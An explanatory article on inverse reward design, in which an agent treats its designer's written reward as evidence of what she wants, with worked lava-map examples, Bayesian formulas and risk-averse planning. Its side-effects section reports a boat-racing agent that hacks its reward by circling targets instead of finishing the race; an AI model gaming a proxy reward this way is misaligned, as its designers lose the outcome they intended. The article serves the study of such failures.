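# Inverse reward design: inferring what a designer wants from the reward function or the words they chose

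## Why should an agent doubt the reward function it was given?

Inverse reward design is a method that uses the reward function a designer wrote for an artificial agent to infer what the designer wants. A reward function is a rule that scores what the agent does or brings about, and an ordinary agent takes those scores at face value and tries to maximize their total. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that the agent instead treat the function as evidence of the designer's wishes and interpret it given the situations the designer had in mind. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to language, where the evidence is a speaker's choice of words.

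The 2017 paper opens with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths along the way, so she rewards getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. It does not occur to her that Rob might meet lava. When Rob does, the terrain recogniser that Alice trained on grass and dirt returns a meaningless label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary number, and Rob may well drive into the lava. Rob pursues the reward Alice wrote perfectly throughout, but that reward differs from the one she meant on terrain she never thought about.

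### Rewards, features and regret

The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by maximising reward. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, here a map divided into squares. A state describes the situation at one moment (for Rob, roughly which square it is on), an action is a move available in that state, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines it as the states, the actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. Planning means searching for behaviour with the highest expected total reward.

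Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with reward functions of a simple kind, weighted sums. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a weight is the number saying how much each unit of that feature adds to the reward. If φ(ξ) stands for the list of features of a trajectory ξ, and w for the list of weights, then

reward of ξ = w · φ(ξ),

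which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose that, in the lava case, Alice gives reaching the target a weight of 10, each dirt square −1 and each grass square −3. On the map she has in mind, a dirt path of six squares leads to the target and scores 10 − 6 = 4, while a straight line over four grass squares scores 10 − 12 = −2. Rob takes the path, as Alice wished. Now suppose Rob is on another map, where the dirt path is eight squares long and a short cut crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava. Alice set no weight for lava, which in a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The path scores 2 and the short cut scores 7, so Rob plans a route through the lava.

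The function Alice wrote is the proxy reward. The true reward captures what she wants, and Rob never sees it. Suppose it matches the proxy except for a weight of −50 on each lava square. The map she had in mind is the training environment, and the map with lava is the test environment. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. By the true reward, the path is worth 2 and the short cut is worth 10 − 3 − 100 = −93, so Rob's regret is 95. His regret in the training environment was zero, so Alice could not have found the problem by testing him there, however long she tried.

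### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls failures like Alice's mishap negative side effects. A designer writes an objective about one aspect of a large environment, and that objective gives no weight to the other aspects, some of which matter a good deal. The paper's example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no designer can expect to list every such disruption in advance.

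Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the designer rewards something connected with the goal and the agent finds an easy way to get the reward without achieving the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

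Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute both failures to a proxy that rewards the same behaviour as the true reward function in the situations the designer considered, but different behaviour elsewhere. In the lava case, one feature is missing from those situations altogether. In the boat race, two features, points and progress, increase together in the races a designer imagines but not in the lagoon. The boat case fits this account only if "training environment" means the races the researchers had in mind, because the lagoon was part of the game on which they trained the agent. If the training environment is the game itself, the proxy had already failed there, and an agent that assumed otherwise would draw the wrong conclusion about what its designers wanted.

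Designers already try to write better rewards. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe reward design as a cycle in which designers test a function and revise it until they find the behaviour acceptable. They point out that in complex applications the designer would have to foresee every obstacle the agent could encounter. A reward function that passes its tests can still fail in situations the tests didn't cover.

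The alternative is to leave the agent uncertain about its reward. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that an agent start by presuming that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. This presumption makes an agent cautious in general, but it gives Rob no reason to trust Alice's weights for dirt and grass more than her omission of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the form of the agent's uncertainty should depend on the environment for which the designer chose the reward.

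### Learning a reward from choices

Uncertainty that responds to evidence calls for Bayes' rule. The agent begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over possible true rewards before it has seen anything. For each candidate reward it asks how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two numbers, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the agent's probabilities after seeing the evidence:

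P(reward | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reward) × P(reward).

When the evidence is something a person did, the middle term requires a model of how people act on what they want. A model of perfect choosers will not do, since a single slip by the person would rule out the truth entirely. The standard substitute is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options more probable without making them certain. If option i has value v_i, then

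P(person picks i) = exp(β v_i) / Σ_j exp(β v_j),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β is the rationality parameter. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) puts the standard reading, moving β from zero to infinity takes the model from completely random choice to choice that is always optimal.

Suppose a person is choosing between a dirt route worth 2 and a grass route worth 1. With β = 1, the probability that they choose the dirt route is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. With β = 3 it is about 95%, and with β = 0 it is exactly 50%. Only the difference between the two values matters, so routes worth 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

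An observer can use the same numbers to infer a preference from a choice. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the dirt route is worth one unit more to this person and that the two routes are worth the same. If the person takes the dirt route and β = 1, that choice had a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the posterior probability of a preference for dirt is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5), or 59%. Ten such choices, each made independently, bring it to about 98%. β determines how much the observer learns from each choice, and if it were zero, the observer would learn nothing from any number of them.

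The softmax rule is older than its use in AI. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula for different reasons. Economists assume that people choose perfectly, but that their preferences include momentary influences the observer cannot see, so their choices look random. If those influences have a particular probability distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the softmax rule follows exactly. Machine-learning researchers usually introduce the randomness by building a preference for varied behaviour directly into the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the rule to people who are still finding out what they like, using their changing estimates of the reward in place of fixed values.

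Softmax has a well-known oddity, though, which is that the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. Theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a person values a lawn and a path equally, softmax gives each a probability of one half. But if we paint a line down the middle of the path and count the two lanes as separate options, softmax predicts that the person will take the path two times in three. Anyone who uses softmax therefore has to decide carefully what the person's options were. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends looking at other models of noisy choice, including ones in which people maximise randomly disturbed values. Rawat and Rust's derivation makes softmax a special case of these, so the disagreement is about what kind of disturbance to assume.

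The best-known application of this reasoning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed, optimal behaviour instead of producing behaviour from a given reward. Ng and Russell posed this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ramachandran and Amir later gave it a Bayesian form, which combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. Rawat and Rust report that, in the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

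But behaviour rarely determines the reward, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this ambiguity as a core difficulty of the field, along with the need to assume a particular link between what people want and what they do. A film of Alice walking to the target along a dirt path would support the conclusion that she dislikes grass, but even a much longer film of the same walk would contain no information about lava.

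### The fallible designer

Writing a reward function is also something a person does, and to treat it as a choice one needs to say what the designer was choosing between and to what end. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had supplied the framework, though with another purpose. They wanted to explain why animals find rewarding so many things, play and exploration for instance, that contribute only indirectly to reproductive success. They separate the reward function, which drives the agent's learning, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h from outside. The best reward function for a given agent is the one whose resulting behaviour has the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

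r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment.

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. In one simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank when it should have been eating.

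In a later experiment, reported in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a small maze of three corridors. A worm appears at the end of one corridor and, once eaten, reappears at the end of another. The agent can see the worm only after reaching it. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm, while an agent moving at random ate about 61. The best reward the researchers found put most of its weight on doing things the agent had not done recently, and with it the agent ate about 409 worms.

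These rewards help because the agents are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan in a version of the same maze with a visible worm. At intermediate planning depths, a reward that differed from the designer's own goal helped a lot. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the advantage disappeared.

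In this line of work, the designer knows what is wanted and departs from it on purpose to make up for the agent's shortcomings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the framework but place the limitation in the designer instead of the agent. Their designer has a true reward, a training environment, a set of proxy rewards to choose from and an expectation of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The true reward replaces the fitness function. She tries to pick a proxy that leads to good behaviour, but succeeds only approximately. The proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes and overlook things. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy she picked.

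The central idea is that the written reward is evidence about the true reward, not its definition. Alice's proxy is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, because if she had preferred grass, the proxy would have produced bad behaviour on the map she was thinking about. But it is no evidence about lava. Whether her true weight for lava is 0, −50 or +50, the proxy sends Rob down the same dirt path in the training environment, so she would have had the same reason to write it. An agent that reasons this way keeps its prior belief about lava and does not assume it may cross lava just because Alice didn't mention it.

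## How does the agent infer the true reward from the proxy?

An agent that treats Alice's reward function as evidence needs a way to update the probability of each possible true reward based on which proxy she chose to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model how a designer with a given true reward would pick a proxy, then use Bayes' rule to infer the probable true rewards from the proxy she picked.

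### The formal problem

Formally, the designer's problem consists of her true reward function, a world model (a Markov decision process without its reward function), the set of available proxies, and an agent model. The agent model gives the probability that the agent will follow a given trajectory when it has a given proxy in a given world.

In the inverse problem, the agent knows all of these except the true reward. It also knows which proxy the designer chose and has a space of candidate true rewards. Several candidates usually fit, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a posterior over them rather than a single answer.

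This definition doesn't involve the test environment, so Rob can compute his posterior before he sets off, and meeting lava later tells him nothing new about what Alice wants. The proxies and the candidate true rewards can also be different kinds of function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) restricts the proxies to weighted sums but allows any true rewards over which the agent can do Bayesian inference, so the designer's wishes can be more complicated than anything she can write down.

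### From true reward to proxy, and back

The key assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward it produces in the training environment. Whether the proxy looks like the true reward doesn't matter. Let w be the weights of a candidate true reward, w̃ the weights of a proxy and M the training environment. To find the probability that a designer who wants w will write w̃, first work out how the agent would behave in M with the proxy w̃. Then average the features of that behaviour, which gives a list φ̄(w̃). Finally, score the list with the true weights and put the score into the softmax rule:

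P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ̄(w′)).

The sum in Z(w) runs over every proxy w′ that the designer could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights can vary continuously. The proxy's weights determine what the agent does, and the true weights determine how good that is. Here β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

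P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w).

Because the formula scores behaviour, it can also handle designers who deliberately choose a proxy that differs from their true reward, like those Singh and colleagues studied. If the model of the agent includes the weakness that made a penalty for thirst useful, the agent will not infer that the designer minds thirst for its own sake.

### Six candidates

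A small version of Alice's problem shows what the formula does. On the training map, Rob can reach the target by a dirt path or a grass path, and there is no lava. Each reward function has weights for dirt, grass and lava, in that order. The dirt path counts as one unit of dirt and the grass path as one unit of grass. The six candidates for the true reward combine "dirt 1, grass 0" or "dirt 0, grass 1" with a lava weight of −10, 0 or +10. Rob initially considers them equally likely, and β is 2. Alice chooses her proxy from the same six functions, and Rob always takes the path that scores best under it. She writes the proxy (1, 0, 0).

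Three of the six proxies would send Rob down the dirt path and three down the grass path. If Alice's true reward favours dirt, the dirt path is worth 1 to her and the grass path 0, so

Z = 3 exp(2) + 3 exp(0) = 22.17 + 3 = 25.17,

and the probability that she writes (1, 0, 0) is 7.39 / 25.17, or 0.294. If her true reward favours grass, her proxy has produced a path worth 0 to her, and the probability is 1 / 25.17, or 0.040. The six likelihoods happen to add up to one, so with a uniform prior they are also the posterior probabilities. Rob is now 88% sure that Alice prefers dirt to grass. Each lava weight still has a probability of one third.

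Changing β affects only the preference between dirt and grass. With β = 0 Rob would be 50% sure that Alice prefers dirt, and with β = 5 he would be 99.3% sure. Each candidate lava weight keeps its probability of one third because neither path contains any lava. The posterior therefore stays uncertain exactly where the training environment gave Alice no reason to choose one weight over another, since there it repeats the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Rob could not have inferred a weight of −10, for example, if his candidates had not included it.

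These figures assume that the agent always takes the best path. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) makes the same assumption. In the 2017 paper, the designer instead expects the agent to follow each trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)). Given (1, 0, 0), Rob would then take the dirt path only 73% of the time. Writing that proxy would help Alice less, so it would be weaker evidence that she prefers dirt. The probability that she does would be 72% instead of 88%, while the probabilities of the lava weights would stay the same.

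Rob's posterior would have been the same if Alice had written (1, 0, 10) or (1, 0, −10), since all three proxies send him down the dirt path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, because they hold that two reward functions which produce similar behaviour in training deserve equal probability, whichever of them the designer wrote. A designer who penalises lava has presumably thought about it, and the model can account for this through the training environment. If Alice had a map with lava in mind, the training environment should contain lava too.

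Suppose the training map offers a third path, made of one unit of lava. A proxy with a lava weight of +10 now sends Rob over the lava, while the other four work as before.

| True reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior, no lava in training | Posterior, lava path in training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −10) | 0.294 | 0.465 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.294 | 0.416 |
| (1, 0, 10) | 0.294 | almost 0 |
| (0, 1, −10) | 0.040 | 0.063 |
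| (0, 1, 0) | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 0.040 | almost 0 |

Rob can now rule out that Alice wants him on the lava. He still cannot tell whether she hates it or doesn't care (he puts the odds at 53 to 47), because the dirt path was the right one to aim for in either case. Even when the training environment contains lava, Rob can learn Alice's weight on lava only to the extent that the weight affects what he should do there.

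### The normalising constant

All the evidence against the +10 candidates in that table comes from Z(w). The exponential in the numerator is exp(2), or 7.39, for all three candidates that favour dirt, because the dirt path is worth 1 under each. But their normalising constants are 16.8, 18.8 and about 970 million. A designer who valued the lava path at 10 could have done far better than a proxy that earned her 1, and would almost certainly have written a different one. Z(w) measures how well the available proxies would have served someone who wanted w, so it depends on w. On the map without lava it was the same for all six candidates, so we could have left it out.

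Z(w) is easy to confuse with the ordinary constant in Bayes' rule. Z(w) makes the probabilities of the proxies add up to one for a particular candidate true reward, so its integral runs over proxies. The constant in Bayes' rule makes the posterior probabilities of the candidates add up to one, so its integral runs over true rewards. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference, one reviewer confused the two and objected that the integral in Z(w) should run over true rewards. The reviewer raised the paper's score after they clarified the passage.

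Z(w) also takes the most computation. Every term in it contains φ̄(w′), and the agent must solve a planning problem in the training environment with w′ as its reward to find φ̄(w′). With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there are ten billion proxies to plan for. Mindermann and colleagues point out that how the agent behaves under a proxy doesn't depend on what the designer truly wants, so a program can plan once for each proxy, store the resulting trajectories and score them again for each new candidate. The constant that runs over true rewards needs no further planning. Even so, to run inverse reward design exactly, with every candidate also available as a proxy, they cut the space of rewards from their usual million to 10,000.

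Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012; first presented in 2006) introduced the term. The usual way to handle a posterior that is too large to compute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its probability. At each step, the program proposes a move from one candidate to another and compares their probabilities. Any constant the two share cancels, so the program doesn't have to compute it. But Z(w) differs between candidates, so the ratio of the two constants stays in the formula. The walk would be exact only if it ran forever, and here each step also requires a calculation that nobody can carry out.

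Murray and colleagues also describe the exchange algorithm, which avoids the problem. Whenever the program proposes a new parameter, it draws an artificial data set from the model with that parameter and uses it in the comparison, which makes the unknown constants cancel. Here the artificial data set would be a proxy written by an imaginary designer who wants the proposed reward. The method requires exact draws from that designer's choices, and producing one may take a lot of planning. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) takes another exact approach, using an unbiased random estimate of the target in the random walk. Work on inverse reward design has mostly approximated Z(w) instead.

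### Sampling the proxies

The more direct approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample w₁, …, w_N. The agent plans for each of these and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate itself in the sum, as though it were one more proxy. Written consistently with the formula for Z(w), their estimate is

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ̄(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φ̄(wᵢ)).

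They report the extra term as an empirical finding, but the lava map suggests why it helps. Suppose the candidate is (1, 0, 10) and the sample contains only the proxies (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), neither of which leads to the lava. The agent would estimate Z as 8.39 and the probability that this designer writes (1, 0, 0) as 0.88. The correct probability is below one in a hundred million. The estimate is far too high because the sample contains no proxy that leads to the lava, the one kind such a designer would actually write. Including the candidate in the sample adds a term of exp(20) to Z, and the estimated probability falls to about 1.5 in a hundred million.

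The equation in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper doesn't quite match this. In the preprint, the first term is just w · φ̄(w), with no exponential. The conference version has the exponential but no β inside it. Without the exponential, the estimate for the lava-loving candidate would be 0.40, so Rob would still find it quite plausible. With the conference version's formula, it would be about 0.0003, which is good enough here, though still far too high.

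Ratner and colleagues use a plain average over sampled proxies whose weights each lie between zero and one, and they leave the candidate out. They then draw true rewards from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, a simple form of the random walk just described. In all these versions, the error in Ẑ carries over into the posterior. Murray and colleagues had used approximate constants in earlier work, and they caution that these can give useful results but that the random walk no longer settles on the correct distribution.

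### Imaginary demonstrations

The other approximation doesn't use alternative proxies. Rob plans once, with the proxy Alice wrote, and records the average features φ̄(w̃) of his behaviour on the training map. He then treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to these imaginary demonstrations.

The version of inverse reinforcement learning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use is the maximum entropy model, in which a demonstrator who wants w produces a trajectory ξ with probability exp(w · φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of that exponential over all trajectories. Multiplying together β demonstrations with average features φ̄(w̃) gives

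exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β.

The numerator is the same as before, but the normalising constant is now a sum over trajectories in the training environment, raised to the power β, instead of a sum over proxies. The exponent β still represents the designer's reliability, but it is now also the number of demonstrations that her one proxy counts as. The more Rob trusts Alice's skill at writing rewards, the more demonstrations he acts as if he has seen.

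With the six candidates and no lava on the map, two imaginary walks along the dirt path give exactly the same posterior as the full calculation, 0.294 and 0.040. But when the lava path is added, the imaginary demonstrations give odds of 62 to 38 that Alice hates lava rather than not caring about it, while the full calculation gives 53 to 47. The results differ because the full calculation depends on how many other proxies would have served the designer well, while the approximation depends on how many other trajectories would have, and these counts need not agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer no bound on the difference. They justify the substitution by arguing that a proxy is only a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment, so evidence about that behaviour ought to carry most of the same information.

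### Why the zero point of a feature doesn't matter

The numbers an engineer attaches to features are partly arbitrary. A sensor might report the amount of grass on a route starting from 0 or from 100, and Rob's conclusions about Alice shouldn't depend on which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that his conclusions stay the same if we add the same list of numbers φ₀ to the features of every trajectory in the training environment.

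Under any proxy w̃, every trajectory's score then changes by the same amount, w̃ · φ₀. The agent's preferences between trajectories stay as they were, and so does its behaviour. The average features of that behaviour become φ̄(w̃) + φ₀. In the numerator of the likelihood this gives

exp(β w · (φ̄(w̃) + φ₀)) = exp(β w · φ₀) × exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)).

The extra factor exp(β w · φ₀) depends on the candidate's weights but not the proxy's, so it multiplies every term of Z(w) equally and cancels with the same factor in the numerator. The likelihood of the proxy is therefore unchanged for every candidate, and so is the posterior. For the imaginary demonstrations, the sum over trajectories is multiplied by exp(w · φ₀), which becomes exp(β w · φ₀) when raised to the power β and also cancels.

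The same cancellation stops a candidate from gaining probability just by giving every path a high value. Adding 5 to the dirt and grass weights of (1, 0, 0) gives (6, 5, 0), which raises the value of both paths by 5 on the map without lava. This would multiply the candidate's score by exp(10), about 22,000, but dividing by Z(w) cancels the increase.

The proof needs φ₀ to be the same for every trajectory. If an engineer adds a constant to the features of each square, a route over eight squares gains more than a route over six, and Rob's preferences may change. This isn't a problem if all trajectories have the same number of time steps. The proof also indicates that the β missing from the first term of the published sampling formula almost certainly belongs there. When the features shift by φ₀, the sampled terms are multiplied by exp(β w · φ₀), but the published first term is multiplied by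 exp(w · φ₀), and these factors cancel only if β is 1.

### A written reward among other kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in many ways besides writing reward functions. They demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm aside or hurry to switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all of these into one scheme, in which each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. To use it, a researcher has to say what the options were and supply a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, but the behaviour it stands for does. The probability of choosing option c is then

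P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × the expected reward r of the behaviour ψ(c)).

For a written reward, the options are the possible proxies, and ψ(w̃) is what the agent would do in the training environment if given w̃. Substituting these recovers the likelihood used in inverse reward design.

| What the person does | The options | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a reward | All available proxies | What the agent would do with that proxy in training |
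| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned motion, smoothly bent to follow the push |
| Uses the off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Praises or scolds | Praise, or a scolding | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
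| Speaks | Every suitable utterance | Any trajectory consistent with the utterance, all equally likely |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state it could be in | Past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the softmax rule throughout. They imagine a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount ε on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the softmax rule has the highest entropy, which means it builds in no further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. On the map without lava, β = 2 describes a designer whose proxies earn her 0.12 less than the best on average.

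The scheme makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence. If the pieces are independent given the true reward, their likelihoods multiply. Suppose that Rob, having learned what he could from Alice's proxy, is about to cross one unit of lava when she switches him off. He treats this as her choice between stopping him, which adds nothing to the reward, and letting him carry on, which adds the lava weight. With β = 2, Alice would almost certainly press the switch if that weight were −10, half the time if it were 0 and almost never if it were +10. Rob's probabilities for these three weights therefore go from one third each to about two thirds, one third and nearly zero. He learns about lava from the switch because one of Alice's two options leads across it, while every proxy she could have chosen led to lava-free behaviour and so gave him no evidence about lava.

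Jeon and colleagues work through a longer example in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They represent the possible rewards by 1,371 sets of weights. They also take β to be infinite, which makes each answer a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. A proxy with equal weights on all three features produces the right motion in two training environments. Many other sets of weights do too, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person in two test environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison then narrow the set until every remaining candidate produces the right motion in all four environments. The answers come from true weights fixed in advance, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test how people respond. In a separate simulation on gridworlds, they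 found demonstrations more informative at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons more useful later for fine-tuning.

The agent knows the options in a comparison because it displayed them, but it has to guess the options behind a demonstration or a written reward. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. The softmax rule makes this problem worse for proxies. Suppose we add to the six proxies 27 more that would also have sent Rob down the dirt path. Alice's preferences and her proxy haven't changed, but the probability that she prefers dirt drops from 88% to 63%, because even a designer who preferred grass would now often pick a dirt proxy by accident. If every available proxy led to the dirt path, Rob would learn nothing from her choice. Alice probably never listed her options, so Rob's confidence depends partly on a set his programmers made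 up.

Researchers still use this scheme widely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback. In one of them, a person assigns a number to a particular state and action, which is like writing a reward function one entry at a time. The same softmax rule underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. Standard practice there is to use a single value of β for all comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β with how much each comparison can be trusted.

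The main practical obstacle is still the size of the option sets. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, formally require a very large or even infinite set of choices. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) agree that the 2020 scheme does not by itself yield a scalable method. They train a neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and fit it jointly to preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each type. They model the chance that a person stops the agent as increasing with its accumulated mistakes, which is richer than treating a stop as a choice between two options. In their benchmarks, learning from several kinds of feedback together beat learning from any one of them, and the resulting behaviour was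 more robust when the researchers altered the environment. The four types don't include written rewards. The method could in principle use them, since it accepts any feedback with an explicit likelihood, but someone would still have to supply Z(w), which depends on the agent's behaviour under all the proxies the designer didn't write.

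## What should an agent do when it is unsure of its reward?

Rob's posterior leaves him fairly sure that Alice prefers dirt to grass and with no idea how she feels about lava, but he still has to pick a route. The textbook rule is to pick the route with the highest expected reward, averaging over the candidate rewards according to their probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against this rule because it ignores the uncertainty that the inference has just produced. When the reward is a weighted sum of features,

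E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ),

so the expected reward of a trajectory is just its reward under the average weights. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly like one that is certain the average weights are the true ones.

In the example with six candidates and no lava in training, the average weights are 0.88 for dirt, 0.12 for grass and 0 for lava. Suppose the test map offers Rob a shortcut with one unit of dirt and one of lava, or a detour with half a unit each of dirt and grass.

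| True reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior | Short cut (1, 0, 1) | Detour (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −10) | 0.294 | −9 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.294 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 10) | 0.294 | 11 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, −10) | 0.040 | −10 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.040 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 0.040 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | | −10 | 0.5 |

An agent that takes the proxy (1, 0, 0) literally scores the short cut 1 and the detour 0.5, so it crosses the lava. After inference, Rob scores the short cut 0.88 instead of 1, and he still crosses the lava if he chooses by average score.

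The algebra holds for any posterior, but Rob's mistake also depends on his prior, in which good and bad lava cancel out. If he had started with probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31% for lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, the average lava weight would be −0.5, the short cut would score 0.38, and he would take the detour. So an agent that maximises expected reward can still be cautious if its prior leans slightly against unfamiliar things, but the spread of its beliefs doesn't affect what it does.

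### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the agent risk-averse. They draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under whichever of these is worst for it:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

If the sample contains all six candidates, the short cut scores −10 and the detour 0.5, and Rob takes the detour.

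This version picks one worst set of weights for the whole trajectory. The total may then no longer split into a separate reward for each state, which ordinary planning methods require, though linear programming can still solve the problem. The alternative takes the minimum afresh at every time step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σ_t min over i of wᵢ · φ(s_t).

The second, per-step rule is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst parts of several candidates into a reward that matches none of them. The detour is worth 0.5 under every candidate. But if Rob walks the dirt half first and the grass half second, the per-step rule scores the detour 0, because it uses a candidate that gives dirt no value while he is on dirt and one that gives grass no value while he is on grass. The short cut still scores −10, so he still takes the detour.

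In an internal comparison before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this choice mattered more than any other, and that the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they had only a limited sample from an approximate posterior. Suppose a route crosses five unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to be good or bad in any one sample. With ten samples, the chance that every terrain is bad in at least one of them is over 99%, which is all the per-step rule needs to recognise each danger. The whole-route rule finds its worst case only if a single sample has all five terrains bad, and the chance of that is 27%. The per-step rule's extra pessimism therefore makes up for gaps in the sample.

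### The reference point

Worst-case planning, unlike planning by expected reward, can change its choice of route when the same amount is subtracted from every route's features. Suppose an engineer recalibrates Rob's sensors so that every route's features drop by (1, 0, 1), the features of the short cut. The short cut becomes (0, 0, 0) and the detour becomes (−0.5, 0.5, −1). The map is the same, and the two average scores still differ by 0.38, so expected reward favors the same route as before. But the short cut now scores 0 under every candidate, while the detour scores −10.5 under (1, 0, 10), so the worst-case planner takes the short cut through the lava.

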